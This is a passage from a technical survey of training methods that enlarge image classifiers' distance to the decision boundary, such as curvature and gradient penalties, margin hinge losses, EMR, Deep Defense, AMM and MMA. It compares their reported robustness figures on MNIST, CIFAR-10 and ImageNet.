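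The CURE penalty compares the loss gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance h away and penalises the squared difference. Only a few directions have high curvature, so CURE uses one where the curvature is known to be high. The distance h cannot be infinitely small because the scores of a ReLU network are linear between kinks. Their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and curvature appears only when there are kinks between the two points being compared.

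On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained with CURE reached 36.3% accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. With a larger network, the figures were 41.4% and 45.8%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that low curvature is a main cause of the robustness that adversarial training produces. The results support this, since CURE never trains on adversarial examples, but other causes may explain the remaining gap.

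The claim that linearity helps against adversarial examples seems to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed these examples on networks being too linear. Both claims can be true, because linearity helps only when the gradient is already small. It then keeps the gradient small over the whole neighbourhood.

### Penalising departures from linearity

Curvature at one scale and in a few directions may miss other ways in which the loss bends. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the largest departure from linearity anywhere within the budget:

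γ = the maximum of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)| over all δ of size at most ε

For any perturbation within the budget ε, the loss is at most ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗ + γ. An image keeps its label as long as its cross-entropy loss stays below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because the true class then has a probability above one half. If the bound is below ln 2, the input margin is larger than ε. In practice this does not prove the margin, because the gradient search used to estimate γ can miss the worst δ and give too low a value.

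Qin and colleagues measured γ on CIFAR-10 networks during adversarial training. It was around 10 when the training attack took only one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 when it took four or more. Training with the weaker attacks left the loss so irregular that later attacks could not follow its gradients to nearby misclassified points. This is called gradient masking, and penalising the gradient only at x does not rule it out.

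Their method, the local linearity regulariser (LLR), penalises both γ and |δ·∇ℓ(x)|, where δ is the perturbation at which linearity fails most. Finding δ requires an inner search, as in adversarial training, but needs fewer steps. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for the same network trained in four ways. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness. The strongest attack aims at each wrong class in turn.

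| Training | No attack | Weak attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| TRADES | 87.4 | 51.6 | 49.5 |
| CURE | 84.3 | 48.6 | 45.4 |
| LLR | 86.8 | 54.2 | 51.1 |

Adversarial training has higher accuracy under the weak attack, but its accuracy falls by eight percentage points under the stronger one, while LLR's falls by three. This would be expected if LLR's loss is closer to linear. On ImageNet, LLR reached 47% robust accuracy at 4/255 on 1,000 test images and trained five times faster than adversarial training.

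All four networks in the table used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, because the argument for LLR assumes a smooth loss. CURE scored 45.4% here, compared with 37.6% as originally published. Qin and colleagues attribute most such improvements to their learning-rate schedule, so the comparison also depends on training details.

Rocamora and colleagues proposed a simpler measure of linearity in 2023. It takes two random points within the budget and a random point on the line between them, and compares the loss at that third point with the value found by interpolating linearly between the losses at the other two. This requires only three loss values, with no search or input gradient.

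### The 2024 ImageNet study

For years, researchers regarded the plain gradient penalty as much weaker than adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, challenged this view on ImageNet. Their loss is the first-order formula with adjusted weights:

0.8 · ℓ(x) + 1.2 · ε · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

with ε = 4/255, converted to the scale on which the network receives its pixels. They computed the penalty by double backpropagation on unmodified ("natural") images only. The network was Swin-B, a vision transformer that had already been trained on clean images, and they trained it for another 100 epochs. They compared it with a leading recipe for adversarial training, using three PGD steps and the same starting point. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, and the cost of one training batch.

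| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Network passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 | 5 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 | 8 | 2.94 |

The penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the compute. Raising its weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the other weight to 0.6 brought robust accuracy to 52.5% but reduced clean accuracy to 76.3%. The gap between the two methods was wider at higher perturbation budgets, but stayed under ten percentage points for every budget up to 32/255 in a test with 100-step PGD. The adversarial training was designed for a budget of 4/255, so training for a smaller one might have done better at 1/255 and 2/255.

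Inflated scores cannot easily account for this result, since AutoAttack includes attacks that do not depend on the scale of the logits. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also doubled the number of iterations in most of AutoAttack's attacks, which raised the success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Adversarial examples built against the adversarially trained network were less effective on the penalised network than those built against it directly, which also suggests that its gradients were not misleading the attacks.

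They trace the earlier failures to the ReLU. To test this, they took copies of a trained ResNet-50 and replaced the ReLUs with GeLUs or SiLUs, two smooth alternatives. They fine-tuned every version for three epochs to restore accuracy, then trained each with the penalty and with adversarial training. The table gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255, in per cent.

| Unit | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
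|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9 / 6.8 | 59.5 / 31.6 |
| GeLU | 60.3 / 30.0 | 59.3 / 32.6 |
| SiLU | 61.8 / 30.6 | 60.6 / 33.4 |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 percentage points with the input-gradient penalty, but by only one point with adversarial training. Double backpropagation cannot account for the jumps in a ReLU network's input gradient, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to lower the penalty.

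Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the same penalty weight for all three units, and the ReLU network lost most of its clean accuracy at that weight, so the table does not show that gradient penalties always fail with ReLUs. Finlay and Oberman had obtained useful robustness from ReLU networks with finite differences, which cross some of the kinks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training smooth networks could collapse without an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a very low initial learning rate, so the choice of unit may not be the only reason earlier attempts disappointed.

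The smooth network's curvature helps explain why a first-order penalty worked so well. Although the penalty has no curvature term, it reduced the average curvature of the loss at clean images from about a million under ordinary training to 0.79, close to the 0.75 that adversarial training gave. Curvature here is the spectral norm of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Along the path of an attack, however, curvature and gradient grew faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one. The penalty controls the loss best at the clean images, which is consistent with the wider gap at larger attack budgets.

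FGSM training minimises nearly the same quantity as the gradient penalty to first order, but it failed on the same transformer. At one point the FGSM-trained network kept 52% accuracy against FGSM but less than 10% against 100-step PGD. The network trained with the gradient penalty had no such collapse.

Two further experiments help show how general the result is. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a smaller network trained with the penalty reached 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 42.1% for adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was eight points higher. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained the transformer so that the gradients of its logits lined up with the edges in each image, without penalising their size, and it reached 35.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet. They argue that image-like gradients cause robustness. However, the boundary can only have moved away if the gradients also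 shrank relative to the logit margin or changed less on the way to the boundary, so the alignment may work through one of these effects.

### A penalty without input gradients

Most of these methods differentiate the network with respect to its input. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (August 2026) proposed a penalty that avoids this step. At each ReLU layer, the method computes how much the ReLUs changed the layer's values. For example, ReLUs turn (3, −2) into (3, 0), a change of (0, 2). The method passes this change through the remaining layers with their ReLUs removed, which gives a vector with one entry per class. Training then multiplies this vector by a random number between −1 and 1, adds the result to the logits, and penalises the network if the shifted logits no longer support its original prediction.

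The extra work consists of partial forward passes before the usual backward pass that updates the weights. An epoch on MNIST took 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 seconds for adversarial training with 40 PGD steps. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in per cent, with l2 budgets as a fraction of the image's norm.

| Budget | No defence | New penalty | 3-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
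|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2, 0.02 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| l2, 0.10 | 71.5 | 88.5 | 92.8 | 93.7 |
| l2, 0.15 | 17.5 | 60.3 | 72.5 | 76.0 |
| l-infinity, 0.10 | 25.0 | 70.1 | 86.5 | 88.7 |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches 3-step PGD training at l2 budgets up to 0.02, but the undefended network also keeps 98.6% accuracy there, so no defence has much room to improve on it. At larger budgets, the penalty improves substantially on no defence, but adversarial training does clearly better, especially in l-infinity.

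Part of the reason is that the method does not use the distance to the boundary. Its vectors depend on how the network responds around an image, and Johnson and Rim acknowledge that the directions of strongest response need not lead to the nearest boundary. The vectors also describe the network only near the original image, before many ReLUs have switched. The reported network had the best validation accuracy out of 25 random starts, and Johnson and Rim do not claim that the results carry over from MNIST to larger images.

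## What happens when the one-step estimate becomes the training loss?

A gradient penalty reduces the denominator of the linearised distance, while the classification loss increases the numerator. Elsayed and colleagues put the whole ratio into the loss. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, so a network cannot lower this loss by inflating its scores. But to keep the computation manageable, they trained with an approximate derivative that does push the network to inflate them.

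### A hinge on the distance

Take an input with true class y and a rival class i. Let mᵢ be the score of y minus the score of i, and let gᵢ be the dual norm of the input gradient of mᵢ. The loss for that rival is

max(0, γ − mᵢ/gᵢ)

where γ is a target distance chosen before training. Once the estimated distance to the rival's boundary reaches γ, the loss is zero and the example stops influencing the weights. Training therefore concentrates on examples close to the boundary, as it does in a support vector machine.

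For a misclassified input, the gap to the winning class is negative, so the estimated distance is negative too. With a target distance of γ = 1, an input 0.5 from the boundary has a loss of 0.5 if it is on the correct side and 1.5 if it is on the wrong side. Minimizing the same loss therefore moves the boundary back across a misclassified input and then away from it, up to the target distance.

With several rival classes, the training loss can be either the largest of their individual losses or the sum. If the estimated distances to two rivals' boundaries are 2 and 1 and γ = 2.5, the individual losses are 0.5 and 1.5, so the maximum is 1.5 and the sum is 2. The maximum matches the definition of the input margin, which depends only on the nearest boundary, but each update then corrects for only one rival. The sum moves every boundary that is closer than γ.

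### Earlier derivations

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) had already derived this ratio for any norm in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, taking the smallest value over the rival classes as the estimate, and used it to build adversarial examples. On a small MNIST network with ordinary training, an l2 perturbation of size 1.5 in the direction given by the formula reduced accuracy from 97.7% to 7.4%. A perturbation of the same size along the loss gradient reduced it to 20.1%. They trained only on perturbations from the loss gradient, because the formula needs a gradient for every class, and did not include the distance in their training loss.

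They also linearised the class probabilities that a network computes from its logits (the softmax outputs), which makes the estimated distance depend on the scale of the scores. For two classes, the estimate becomes sinh(m)/g instead of m/g, where sinh(m) = (eᵐ − e⁻ᵐ)/2. For a linear classifier with m = 2 and g = 4, the true distance is 0.5, but the estimate from probabilities is 0.91, and tripling the scores raises it to 16.8. This dependence on scale mattered little for finding adversarial examples of a fixed size, which requires only a direction, but it would make the estimate a poor training target.

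Matyasko and Chau (2017), in *Margin maximization for robust classification using deep learning*, did put the distance into the training objective. They generalised the support vector machine to deep networks and showed that their objective is equivalent to robust optimisation, which means minimising the worst loss over a set of permitted perturbations. The connection is easy to check for a linear classifier with the support vector machine's own loss, max(0, 1 − m). A perturbation of size ε can lower m by ε‖w‖∗, so the worst loss is

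max(0, 1 − m + ε‖w‖∗)

This loss is zero only if m/‖w‖∗ is at least ε + 1/‖w‖∗, so the boundary must be more than ε away. Matyasko and Chau reported better robustness and less overfitting on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

A year later, in *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, Matyasko and Chau (2018) questioned whether one perturbation size suits every image, since distances to the boundary can differ greatly between examples. The same objection applies to a single target γ. If two training images of different classes are 1.5 apart, no boundary between them can be at least 1 away from both. Minimizing the hinge loss then produces a compromise between the two, and a γ that is too large produces many such compromises.

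Elsayed and colleagues' version needs only one linearisation per image. Guo and Zhang describe it as a simpler and less computationally demanding form of Deep Defense. That method, from the same period, estimates the distance with repeated steps like DeepFool's.

### Holding the denominator constant

Since gᵢ is the norm of a derivative with respect to the input, differentiating it with respect to the weights requires double backpropagation. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this by treating gᵢ as a constant during the backward pass, though they still recomputed it in every forward pass.

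Consider one rival with m = 2, g = 4 and γ = 1. The distance is 0.5 and so is the loss. For small changes dm and dg, the distance m/g changes by

dm/g − m·dg/g² = 0.25 dm − 0.125 dg

The shortcut holds g at 4, so only the 0.25 dm term remains. The table compares the distance after several possible updates with the value obtained under this shortcut.

| Update | m | g | Distance assumed by the shortcut | Linearised distance |
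|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All scores grow by 10% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Only m grows by 10% | 2.2 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| m grows by 10%, g by 25% | 2.2 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Only g falls, by 25% | 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The shortcut gives three of the updates the same credit, even though one enlarges the distance, one leaves it unchanged and one reduces it. It gives no credit to the last update, which enlarges the distance most. So training can use its updates to scale up the scores, and no term in the derivative favors reducing the input gradient.

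The updates are those of an ordinary hinge loss on the logit margin, with the target set to γg and each example weighted by 1/g. In the example, the logit margin must reach 4. If the scores double, g doubles and the target rises to 8, so a network can never reach the target by scaling alone. The value of the loss stays correct, but its derivative points partly toward larger scores, which do not reduce the loss.

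How much of an update is wasted depends on where the boundary already is. Let f(x) = w·x with w = (0, 1), and take a positive example at (2, 1), whose l2 distance is 1. The full derivative of the distance with respect to w is (2, 0), while the shortcut gives (2, 1). The extra (0, 1) is parallel to w, so it only makes w longer. After a step of half this size, the full derivative gives w = (1, 1) and a distance of 2.12, and the shortcut gives w = (1, 1.5) and a distance of 1.94. Both are fairly close to 2.24, the largest distance possible for a boundary through the origin. If the example were at (0.2, 1), the boundary would already be almost as far away as it can be, and nearly all of the shortcut update would lengthen w.

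A longer weight vector also slows later training. When w is ten times as long, the factor 1/g makes each update a tenth the size, and an update of a given size turns w by a tenth as much. At the same learning rate, the boundary therefore turns 100 times more slowly. Weight decay counteracts this.

Elsayed and colleagues compared training with and without the shortcut on MNIST and found hardly any difference in accuracy. This is reasonable support for using the shortcut to train accurate classifiers, but it doesn't show whether the distances were equally large, since two networks with the same accuracy can have very different input margins. The shortcut also saved a lot of computation, and training with it took only 20% to 60% longer than with an ordinary loss, depending on the task. The derivative of the true distance avoids the scaling problem because it uses the score gap at the nearest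 boundary point, where the gap is zero and scaling cannot change it.

### Distances at hidden layers

Elsayed and colleagues also applied the loss to the network's hidden layers. A layer's values are the input to the rest of the network, so we can estimate how far they would have to move before the label changed. The numerator is the same as before, but the gradient in the denominator is with respect to the layer's values. Each chosen layer has its own hinge loss, and these losses are added together.

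A distance measured in a hidden layer depends on the scale of that layer's values. In a network with one input x, one hidden value h = 2x and logit margin m = 2h, the input x = 0.5 gives h = 1 and m = 2. The distance to the boundary is then 2/4 = 0.5 in the input and 2/2 = 1 in the hidden layer. The next table shows the effect of rescaling the two layers.

| Layers | h | m | Input distance | Hidden distance |
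|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 2x, m = 2h | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| h = 20x, m = 0.2h | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| h = 4x, m = 2h | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

In the second row, the network computes the same function, but the hidden distance is ten times larger. In the third, doubling the first layer also doubles the hidden distance. Using the full derivative would not prevent this, because the gradient with respect to h stays the same while m grows. Scaling does not change the ratio at the input, where the problem comes only from the shortcut, but at a hidden layer the ratio itself can grow without any change in the boundary.

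A large hidden distance guarantees a large input margin only if the earlier layers do not stretch distances too much. If they enlarge any change by a factor of at most L, the input margin is at least the true hidden distance divided by L. In the second row, L is 20, so this bound is 10/20, which matches the 0.5. Guo and Zhang discuss this distortion and cite work by An and colleagues, who constrained the middle layers so that they never enlarge distances.

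Huang and colleagues had met the same difficulty when they perturbed a hidden layer instead of the image during training. On the small MNIST network, accuracy under their strongest attack was 64.6% with hidden-layer perturbations and 86.2% with image perturbations. On CIFAR-10, at an l2 size of 0.5, the corresponding figures were 57.4% and 75.9%, compared with 73.8% for a similar network with ordinary training. Training with hidden-layer perturbations had thus made the CIFAR-10 network less robust than ordinary training did. They found that small changes to the image grew much larger at the hidden layer, and they left open how to prevent this.

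These results show that protection at a hidden layer need not carry over to the input. They come from adversarial training with fixed-size perturbations, so they do not show that Elsayed and colleagues' hidden-layer hinge fails. Hidden-layer distances are also used to predict how well a network will do on new data. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) measures them for this purpose with a modified DeepFool.

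### The experiments of 2018

Elsayed and colleagues compared their loss with conventional ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They tested how well networks learned from wrongly labelled data and from few examples, and how well they resisted attack.

For the first test, they replaced a share of the training labels with wrong ones and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images. With 80% of the MNIST labels corrupted, a network with the margin loss on all its layers classified 96.4% of test images correctly, against 93.9% for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and so made about 40% fewer errors. Accuracy can stay this high because the wrong labels are spread over nine classes, so the correct label is still the most common one for each digit. The margin loss also did better than conventional losses in networks trained on small parts of the training set.

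Neither result measures the distance to the boundary. A wide margin could explain both, but the hinge has other effects. It gives zero loss to examples that have reached the target, and it weights each of the others by 1/g, which changes how much influence a mislabelled image has.

The attacks come closer to testing distance. Elsayed and colleagues used FGSM and its iterated version, computing perturbations from either the network under attack or a different one. Their networks were more accurate under attack than networks trained on standard losses, by up to 21% on MNIST, 14% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on ImageNet, though typically by less.

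Both attacks were common at the time, but they are weak by current standards. They follow the gradient of the classification loss. Inflated scores can flatten that gradient, and the shortcut encourages inflated scores. An attack that ignores the scale of the scores, such as the second version of PGD in AutoAttack, would show whether the boundary had moved or the gradient had become uninformative. Researchers tested the training loss again with stronger attacks in 2025.

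### Effective Margin Regularization

Because cross-entropy also rewards inflated scores, Liu and Chan (2022) take a different approach in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*. Their "effective margin" is the linearised l2 distance.

Effective Margin Regularization (EMR) keeps cross-entropy to raise the score gaps and adds a penalty on the gradients:

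loss = cross-entropy + λ × (sum over all classes of the squared l2 norm of that class's logit gradient)

This is the Jacobian penalty that Jakubovitz and Giryes had already used, except that the norm is squared. It grows when the scores are inflated. Unlike the shortcut, it involves differentiating the gradient norms with respect to the weights, so it acts directly on the denominator. However, the loss no longer sets a target distance to the boundary.

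Liu and Chan tested EMR on an MNIST network with four hidden layers, which they attacked with 20-step PGD at an l-infinity budget of 0.1. L-Softmax is a loss that enlarges a margin at the output layer only. The number after "weight decay" is the strength of the decay.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Mean effective margin, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.0001 | 98.3 | 4.7 | 0.79 |
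| Ordinary, weight decay 0.01 | 96.5 | 48.4 | 1.31 |
| L-Softmax, weight decay 0.01 | 98.0 | 60.6 | 1.91 |
| EMR, weight decay 0.001 | 97.5 | 87.6 | 2.24 |
| Adversarial training, weight decay 0.001 | 98.7 | 92.6 | 2.34 |

Weight decay alone raised accuracy under PGD tenfold, a surprisingly large effect. Limiting the scale of the weights therefore matters, but its benefit is limited, and at a weight decay strength of 0.1, accuracy under PGD fell back to 34.1%. EMR came much closer to adversarial training without using adversarial examples. Its mean effective margin was 4.41 on the training images, almost twice the value on test images, so about half of the distance gained in training did not carry over to new data.

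The mean effective margin is risky to use as a score on its own. The L-Softmax network with the strongest weight decay had the largest mean, 3.21, but classified only 17.8% of test images correctly. Its mean was probably high despite the errors because it covers only correctly classified images, as in Liu and Chan's plots.

The test used a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, attacked with 10-step PGD at a budget of about 8/255. EMR roughly tripled the linearised distance, raising the mean effective margin from 0.23 to 0.70, and increased accuracy under attack from 0.5% to 16.4%. Clean accuracy fell from 83.0% to 69.8%. Adversarial training reached a margin of 1.03 and 32.6% accuracy under attack, about twice that of EMR.

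The full penalty takes one backward pass per class, so Liu and Chan used an approximation for larger networks. They average the logits, giving more weight to the larger ones, and penalise the gradient of that average. A higher temperature setting makes the weights more equal. Gradients of different classes can cancel in the average. If two classes have the gradients (3, 4) and (−3, −4), equal weights give an average of zero, although the gradient of their score gap has norm 10. Liu and Chan found that high temperatures generally worked better when combined with adversarial training. With exactly equal weights, the penalty would act only on the mean logit, which has no effect on the predicted class, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from enlarging the effective margin.

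They then added the approximate penalty to adversarial training of WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10. Hypersphere embedding is a competing method that removes the scale of the last layer's inputs and weights. All figures are percentages and use the same budget.

| Training | No attack | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.4 | 52.3 | 50.3 |
| with a penalty on the loss gradient | 87.5 | 52.4 | 50.4 |
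| with hypersphere embedding | 84.5 | 59.8 | 51.9 |
| with EMR | 85.7 | 54.6 | 52.2 |

The penalty on the loss gradient made almost no difference, while EMR's penalty on the logit gradients raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by nearly two percentage points. This fits the argument that the loss gradient can shrink without the boundary moving. However, adding EMR to TRADES raised robust accuracy only from 52.2% to 52.7%. Hypersphere embedding gained 7.5 points under PGD but only 1.6 under AutoAttack, so most of its apparent advantage came from PGD failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

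Liu and Chan did not compare EMR with Elsayed and colleagues' loss, so their results don't show whether penalising the denominator works better than holding it constant.

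## How can a network be trained on the distance that an attack finds?

The one-step losses estimate the distance from the scores and gradient at the original image, and this estimate can be inaccurate. A minimum-norm attack usually gives a better estimate because it finds a point on the boundary. But the attack takes many steps to find that point, and training requires the derivative of the distance with respect to the weights. The earliest method that trains on this distance differentiates through all the steps. Later methods use a short formula that needs only the final boundary point.

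### The derivative of the distance

Let m be the logit margin, x a correctly classified input, x̂ the nearest boundary point and R the distance between them, which is the input margin. At x̂ the logit margin is zero. A small change dθ in the weights changes it there to ∇θm(x̂)·dθ, where ∇θ is the gradient with respect to the weights. If this number is positive, x̂ is now on the correct side, and an attacker has to go a little farther to bring the logit margin back to zero. Each extra unit of distance lowers the logit margin by at most the dual norm of its input gradient, so

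change in R = ∇θm(x̂)·dθ / ‖∇xm(x̂)‖∗

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) prove this for every lp norm from l1 to l-infinity in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*. Their proof uses two properties of x̂. First, x̂ stays on the boundary as the weights change, so the effects of the new weights and of x̂'s movement on m must cancel. Second, x̂ is the boundary point nearest to x, so, to first order, moving it along the boundary doesn't change its distance from x.

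As a shortcut, Elsayed and colleagues hold the denominator of the linearised distance constant, which gives the derivative ∇θm(x) / ‖∇xm(x)‖∗. This is the same expression, evaluated at the original input instead of the boundary point. In the earlier linear example, with w = (0, 1) and the input (2, 1), the gradient of m with respect to the weights at any point is the point itself. The shortcut therefore gave the input, (2, 1), and the full derivative gave the nearest boundary point, (2, 0).

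In a network with ReLUs, the choice of point can matter much more. Suppose the input is a single number x and the logit margin is

m = x − a · max(0, 2 − x)

with a = 1. The boundary is at x = 1, so the input x = 3 is at distance 2. The ReLU is off at x = 3, where m = 3 and the slope is 1, and the linearised distance is therefore 3 whatever the value of a. Its derivative with respect to a is zero, with or without the shortcut. At the boundary point the ReLU is on, the derivative of m with respect to a is −1 and the slope is 2, so the formula gives −0.5. Raising a from 1 to 1.1 does move the boundary from 1 to about 1.05. A loss that uses only the original input cannot adjust this weight to enlarge the distance.

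The formula needs m to be differentiable at x̂, in both the input and the weights, and x̂ to move smoothly as the weights change. The first condition fails at a ReLU kink or where two rival classes tie. The second fails when two parts of the boundary are equally close to the input, because a tiny update can make the nearest point jump between them. An update can also make a piece of the boundary vanish. Xu and colleagues show that x̂ only has to be the nearest to the input among the boundary points around it, which helps because no practical attack is guaranteed to find the nearest point on the whole boundary.

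DeepFool's perturbations on large networks are often far from perpendicular to the boundary. If the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient is 0.2, the l2 distance along the perturbation changes five times as fast as the formula for a perpendicular perturbation gives, because the logit margin falls only a fifth as fast in that direction as it does perpendicular to the boundary.

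Where the formula applies, it takes little compute, because it contains no second derivatives and its numerator needs only one ordinary backward pass at x̂. Nearly all the computation goes into finding x̂.

### Deep Defense: differentiating through DeepFool

*Deep Defense* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2018) trains the network directly on the distance that DeepFool finds. It treats the DeepFool perturbation of each training image as a function of the weights and backpropagates through every step that produced it. Each step contains the gradient of the scores with respect to the image, so backpropagation involves second derivatives. Yan, Guo and Zhang compute these with a second network that shares the classifier's weights and runs its layers in reverse, so that the input gradient becomes the output of a forward pass.

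Let ρ be the size of an image's DeepFool perturbation divided by the norm of the image. The training loss is

cross-entropy + λ × [sum of exp(−cρ) over correctly classified images + sum of exp(dρ) over misclassified ones]

For a misclassified image, DeepFool perturbs the image toward the true class, and training is meant to reduce the distance so that the image is classified correctly. Because of the exponential, images already far from the boundary don't dominate the term. With c = 25, the value used in most of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, an image with ρ = 0.1 has about 12 times as much influence as one with ρ = 0.2.

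How well differentiating through the loop works depends on the steps DeepFool takes. In the ReLU example, DeepFool's first step goes from 3 to 0, the label changes and the attack stops. It returns a distance of 3, and the derivative with respect to a is still zero. With a = −0.5, the boundary is at −2, so the first step falls short and a second step starts from a point where the ReLU is on. The derivative through both steps is then −8, which is correct. The method therefore improves on a one-step loss mainly where DeepFool takes more than one step. Yan and colleagues later reported that DeepFool takes about one to three steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and three to six on ImageNet.

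They fine-tuned trained networks for 5 epochs on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. The table gives values before and after fine-tuning. Distances are average l2 sizes, and the PGD budget is an l-infinity size of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01, or about 2.6/255, on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | DeepFool distance | Carlini–Wagner distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.31 → 98.65 | 1.2 → 33.2 | 0.81 → 1.64 | 0.84 → 1.58 |
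| LeNet, MNIST | 99.02 → 99.34 | 26.2 → 64.5 | 1.48 → 2.05 | 1.40 → 1.84 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 79.74 → 81.70 | 21.3 → 45.1 | 0.18 → 0.36 | 0.29 → 0.47 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 89.64 → 89.96 | 34.4 → 51.1 | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.41 → 0.50 |

Clean accuracy rose on every network, which is unusual for a defence. On ImageNet, the DeepFool distance grew by about half for AlexNet and ResNet-18, and clean accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

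The PGD column matters most, since PGD played no part in the training. On Network in Network, ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of DeepFool examples reached 45.5% under PGD, so backpropagating through DeepFool added about six points. But the PGD budget on CIFAR-10 is less than a third of the usual 8/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack also found larger distances than DeepFool on both CIFAR-10 networks, so it was not working well there, though it is normally much the stronger of the two. Yan and colleagues did not compare their method with PGD training, either in robustness or in the computation required.

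### Adversarial Margin Maximization: counting the nearest examples

A year later, the same three researchers used the method to try to improve accuracy on unperturbed inputs. In *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019), they point out that the theoretical guarantee for large margins depends on the smallest distance in the training set rather than the average.

Their toy data show that the two goals can favour very different boundaries. One class fills a thin vertical strip at x = −1, with y running from −4 to 2. The other fills a strip at x = 1, with y from −2 to 4. The vertical line x = 0 separates them perfectly, with every point at a distance of about 1. If misclassified points count as negative distances, the line through the origin with the highest average distance is perpendicular to the line joining the class centres, (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Its average is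 about 1.41, yet it misclassifies a sixth of the points, because the average gives points far from the boundary as much weight as points next to it.

Adversarial Margin Maximization (AMM) keeps the exponential and the backpropagation through DeepFool, but drops the division by the image's norm. A correctly classified image counts only if its perturbation is the smallest in its class within the current batch and among the smallest 20% of the whole batch. Using only the training image nearest the decision boundary would match the theory better, but training would take far too long because nearly every image would contribute nothing.

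On a fully connected MNIST network, the choice of which images count turned out to matter a great deal:

| Training | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.79 |
| Average over all images, no exponential | 2.26 |
| Average over all images, exponential | 0.94 |
| Nearest images only, no exponential | 1.28 |
| Nearest images only, exponential | 0.90 |
| Nearest images only, exponential, input gradients held constant | 1.46 |

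Maximising the plain average made the network worse than ordinary training. The exponential accounts for most of the improvement, and selecting images as well adds little. The last row shows the result of using the shortcut of Elsayed and colleagues, who had found that it hardly affected accuracy on MNIST. Here it removed more than half of the gain. The two tests differ in the network, the number of steps and the loss, so the results don't strictly conflict, but the shortcut can evidently do harm.

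On larger networks, the measured distance roughly doubled while the error fell only slightly. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, the distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 and the error fell from 5.96% to 5.75%. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the distance rose from 0.82 to 1.74 and the error fell from 23.85% to 23.54%. Yan and colleagues measured these distances with DeepFool, the attack they had trained against, and did not report robust accuracy. Clean accuracy improved much more when data were scarce or badly labeled. The MNIST network trained on 20,000 images with AMM slightly outperformed one trained on all 60,000 without it. When 55,000 of the 60,000 images had random labels, the error stayed below 10% with AMM but exceeded 40% with ordinary training.

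An epoch of AMM took 6 to 14 times as long as an epoch of ordinary training and needed 2 to 4 times the memory. PGD training with k steps computes k + 1 gradients for every one in ordinary training, so an epoch of AMM takes about as long as an epoch of PGD training with 5 to 13 steps.

### MMA: adversarial training at the boundary point

Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, which Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) introduced in *MMA Training*, avoids second derivatives. For each correctly classified image, it runs PGD at some budget to get a direction. If the resulting point is misclassified, the method searches between that point and the image for the place where the label changes. If not, it searches farther out along the same line. It then trains on the boundary point with the usual cross-entropy loss, as in ordinary adversarial training. Images that the network already misclassifies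 enter the loss unperturbed.

This can enlarge the distance even though the distance doesn't appear in the loss. With two classes, the cross-entropy at x̂ is ln(1 + e^−m), and its derivative with respect to m is −1/2 at m = 0. A gradient descent step on this loss therefore moves the weights along ∇θm(x̂), which is the numerator of the derivative of the distance. With more classes the match is approximate, because cross-entropy depends on all the rival scores.

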